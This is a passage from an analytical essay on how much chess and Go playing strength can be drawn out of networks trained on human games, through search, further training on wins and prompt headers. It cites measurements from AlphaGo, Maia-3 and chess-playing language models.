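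The clearest measurements come from Leela networks, which did not learn from human games. Monroe and colleagues found that choosing moves by value, instead of playing the most likely move, added 92 rating points to one network and 72 to another but used an estimated 20 times as much computation.

There seems to be no equally direct test on a network trained only on human games. The nearest evidence is the search by Jacob and colleagues, which grew stronger the more it relied on a human-trained network's value estimates, but it also looked several moves ahead. Training on a small archive can make value estimates unreliable, as happened during AlphaGo's development. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on complete human games, its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorised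 results instead of learning to judge positions. The archive held 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 game results. Maia-3 learned from a much larger archive, so its value estimates may be more useful for choosing moves.

Networks that learned their value estimates from an engine are a different case, even when they play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10 million chess games, using about 15 billion data points from Stockfish, an engine stronger than any human. The best network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. In Badanin's tests, the smallest of these networks was rated 2403, compared with 2271 for Maia-3, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. Maia-3 is therefore unlikely to be limited by its size.

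### AlphaGo's search around a human-trained network

AlphaGo's designers trained its first network on games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the KGS server. Its best version predicted 57.0% of the players' moves in new positions, up from a previous best of 44.4%. Silver and colleagues also measured how strongly different versions played without search by matching each against the version AlphaGo used. The number of filters measures a network's width, and "averaged" means that the program combined the predictions for all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

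| Network | Expert moves matched | Games won against AlphaGo's network |
|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% |
| 192 filters (AlphaGo's network) | 55.4% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% |
| 256 filters, averaged | 57.0% | 69% |
| 192 filters, averaged, given only the stones and recent moves | 55.7% | 32% |

In the first three rows, small gains in accuracy come with large gains in strength. Going from 192 to 256 filters added half a point of accuracy and about 120 rating points. But averaging added another 1.1 points of accuracy and almost no strength. The network in the last row predicted slightly better than AlphaGo's but lost two thirds of its games against it. Unlike the others, it received no inputs about captures or ladders, which are long forced sequences that a simple search can work out. Those inputs supplied tactical information directly, and they helped a network win more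 than they helped it predict.

AlphaGo's search used the human-trained network to decide which moves to examine. To judge a position, one version played the game out to the end with a fast, simple model and recorded who won. This fast model had also learned from human games, but it matched only 24.2% of expert moves. Silver and colleagues rated versions with different parts removed, giving each five seconds per move.

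| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 1517 |
| Playout search guided by a simple pattern model | 1457 |
| Playout search guided by the human-trained network | 2416 |
| The same, with a value network trained on self-play | 2890 |

The second row is close to the control that the test requires. It had the same playouts and thinking time but lacked the human-trained network, and it was 959 points weaker. So neither the search nor the network can account for the 2416 by itself. The network selected moves worth examining, and the search tested which of them succeeded. The control still had some Go knowledge, because its pattern model also came from human games, and a control with none would probably have done even worse.

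Five seconds at about 1,000 playouts per second on each of 40 threads allows roughly 200,000 playouts. A person who looked at that many continuations would also choose better moves, so the gain isn't evidence that the network had already learned those moves.

Search seems to have raised the network from well below the human players in its training games, who were ranked 6 to 9 dan, to about their level. Crazy Stone, a program ranked 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1929, and Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank. On that basis, the network alone played at about 4 dan and the searching version at about 8 dan. AlphaGo reached its full strength only with the value network, which had learned from self-play.

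Silver and colleagues also took a copy of the human-trained network and trained it further by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. They suggest this may be because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on the single best one. A search can check several candidates, so it benefits from variety.

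The effect can be large because the search formula gives an untried move a bonus proportional to the move's probability and to the square root of the number of rounds so far. If the human-trained network gives the best move a probability of 20% and the improved copy gives it 1%, the bonus is 20 times smaller with the copy, and the search needs 400 times as many rounds to bring it to the same size. A network that predicts people well can therefore guide the search better than a network that plays better. For judging positions, however, AlphaGo did better with a value network based on the improved copy's games than with one based on the human-trained network's games.

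Carlson's recent chess system, Matilda, uses Stockfish to evaluate the moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability. Badanin rated it at about 3009, 738 points above Maia-3 alone. Stockfish plays far better than any human without help from a human-trained network, so a control would also become very strong. Most of the gain is therefore added by Stockfish's own knowledge rather than drawn out of Maia-3.

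### Further training on wins

AlphaGo's improved copy learned from results alone. After each game, training made each of the winner's moves slightly more likely and each of the loser's moves slightly less likely. It used 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128), eight times as many as the human archive contained. An 80% score corresponds to about 240 rating points.

Since each result supplies at most 1 bit, the training brought in up to 1.28 million bits. Naming one move out of about 250, a typical number in Go, takes about 8 bits, so this was enough to specify the move in 160,000 positions. Most of the gain could therefore have come from teaching the network something new. Silver and colleagues didn't give the same training to a network with no knowledge of Go, so there is no control at this scale. AlphaGo Zero later showed that self-play with search can produce superhuman play from random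 weights. If a method can teach the whole game from nothing, a large gain after millions of games is weak evidence of what the network knew at the start.

A large gain after very little training would be much more informative. The win-or-loss results of 100 games supply at most 100 bits, enough to specify a move in about 12 Go positions. If a network gained 300 rating points from training on those results, it could not have learned the necessary Go from them. It must already have had most of the ability, and the training must have changed how the network used that ability.

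The training rule also favours ability that is close to the surface. Take a choice between two moves, where the network plays the better one with probability *p*. The expected push towards the better move is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in average result)

At p = 20% the first factor is 0.16, and at p = 0.1% it is about 0.001. The network learns the value of the 20% move 160 times faster because it plays that move often enough for the resulting wins to affect training. Quick gains therefore probably come from moves the network already played fairly often, so some of that strength was already visible in its probabilities.

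No one seems to have published such a short experiment on a human-move predictor. Badanin did something related by training copies of a CHSM8 model on the games of 14 top players, past and present. Each copy was trained on one player's games, between about 1,000 and 10,000 of them, in two passes. If the base model had much unused strength, this training might have brought it out. The copy trained on Magnus Carlsen's games was rated 1903 and the base model 1890, a difference within the margin of error. All 14 copies stayed within 40 points of the base model.

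This is limited evidence that stronger play is hard to draw out of the model. The training rewarded the copies for matching each player's moves, not for winning. The base model had already learned mostly from strong players, so Carlsen's games may not have indicated a very different level of play. A network that chooses each move in a single pass may also be unable to find what Carlsen finds by calculation, whatever games it learns from.

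### Language models and the form of the prompt

General language models learn chess from game records and other text. They have no rating input, but the header of a game record can serve the same purpose. Records headed with grandmasters' names or high ratings usually contain better moves, so a model that continues the text should predict better moves after such a header. Siu and Istead used headers this way when they tested GPT-3.5, giving it a grandmaster header in tests on openings and a header with the players' ratings and the time control in other tests.

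A header contains no information about the position and requires no extra passes through the model, so a better header can only draw out ability the model already has. It would presumably not help a model that had barely learned the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested one such model, a version of GPT-2 that lost every game against the weakest Stockfish level because it kept making illegal moves. The paper attributes this partly to short training. It cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5.

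The paper also reports on a language model trained on games in which a strong engine always played White. Its rating was about 2000 when it played White and 1301 overall. The model may have learned that White plays well and Black doesn't, and so predicted weaker moves for Black even where it could have found better ones. Or it may never have learned to play Black well, because it had seen few good moves by Black. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the model on a small number of games in which Black plays well. If its play as Black improved quickly, that would favour the first explanation.

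Siu and Istead also found that minor changes in wording or format noticeably alter UniMaia's predictions, especially with unusual prompts. The result from one prompt is therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do. Trying 1,000 prompts and keeping the best adds about 10 bits of information, which is still negligible, but the best prompt's score will be partly luck, so it needs testing again on new games.

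Differences between tests can look like effects of the prompt. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites a rating of about 1300 for a 50-million-parameter language model trained only on game records, while Badanin measured 1873 for Karvonen's network of about that size. Badanin's program considers only legal moves, but the cited model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. At that rate, the model would make an illegal move in about 8% of games with 40 moves per side, too few to explain a gap of more than 500 points. Different opponents and rating scales probably explain most of the gap.

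Siu and Istead chose GPT-3.5 because of a 2023 report that newer GPT models, though generally more capable, often made illegal moves. By October 2026 general language models had become much better players. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for its system, Queen, and an expected score of 94.6% against Google's Gemini, which implies a rating of about 2200 for Gemini. Gemini's rating can't be attributed to human game records alone, because its training may have included engine games and direct practice at chess.

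Queen was clearly taught to play better, gaining 915 points from a starting rating of 1782 over seven rounds of training on the results of searches. It also writes out its reasoning before it moves, which took about 35 seconds per move in Badanin's tests, compared with 13 milliseconds for Maia-3. Prompting a language model to reason step by step therefore adds computation, much as a search does, so a gain from such a prompt is harder to classify than a gain from a better header.

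C1, a language model with 4 billion parameters, solves 48.1% of the chess problems in its designers' tests, more than many larger models. But in 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a 2000 rating, it drew 12 and won none. Badanin attributes this to its training on problems rather than whole games. C1 may be capable of better chess than its games show, but being given a problem also reveals that there is something to find, a hint that is missing in a game.
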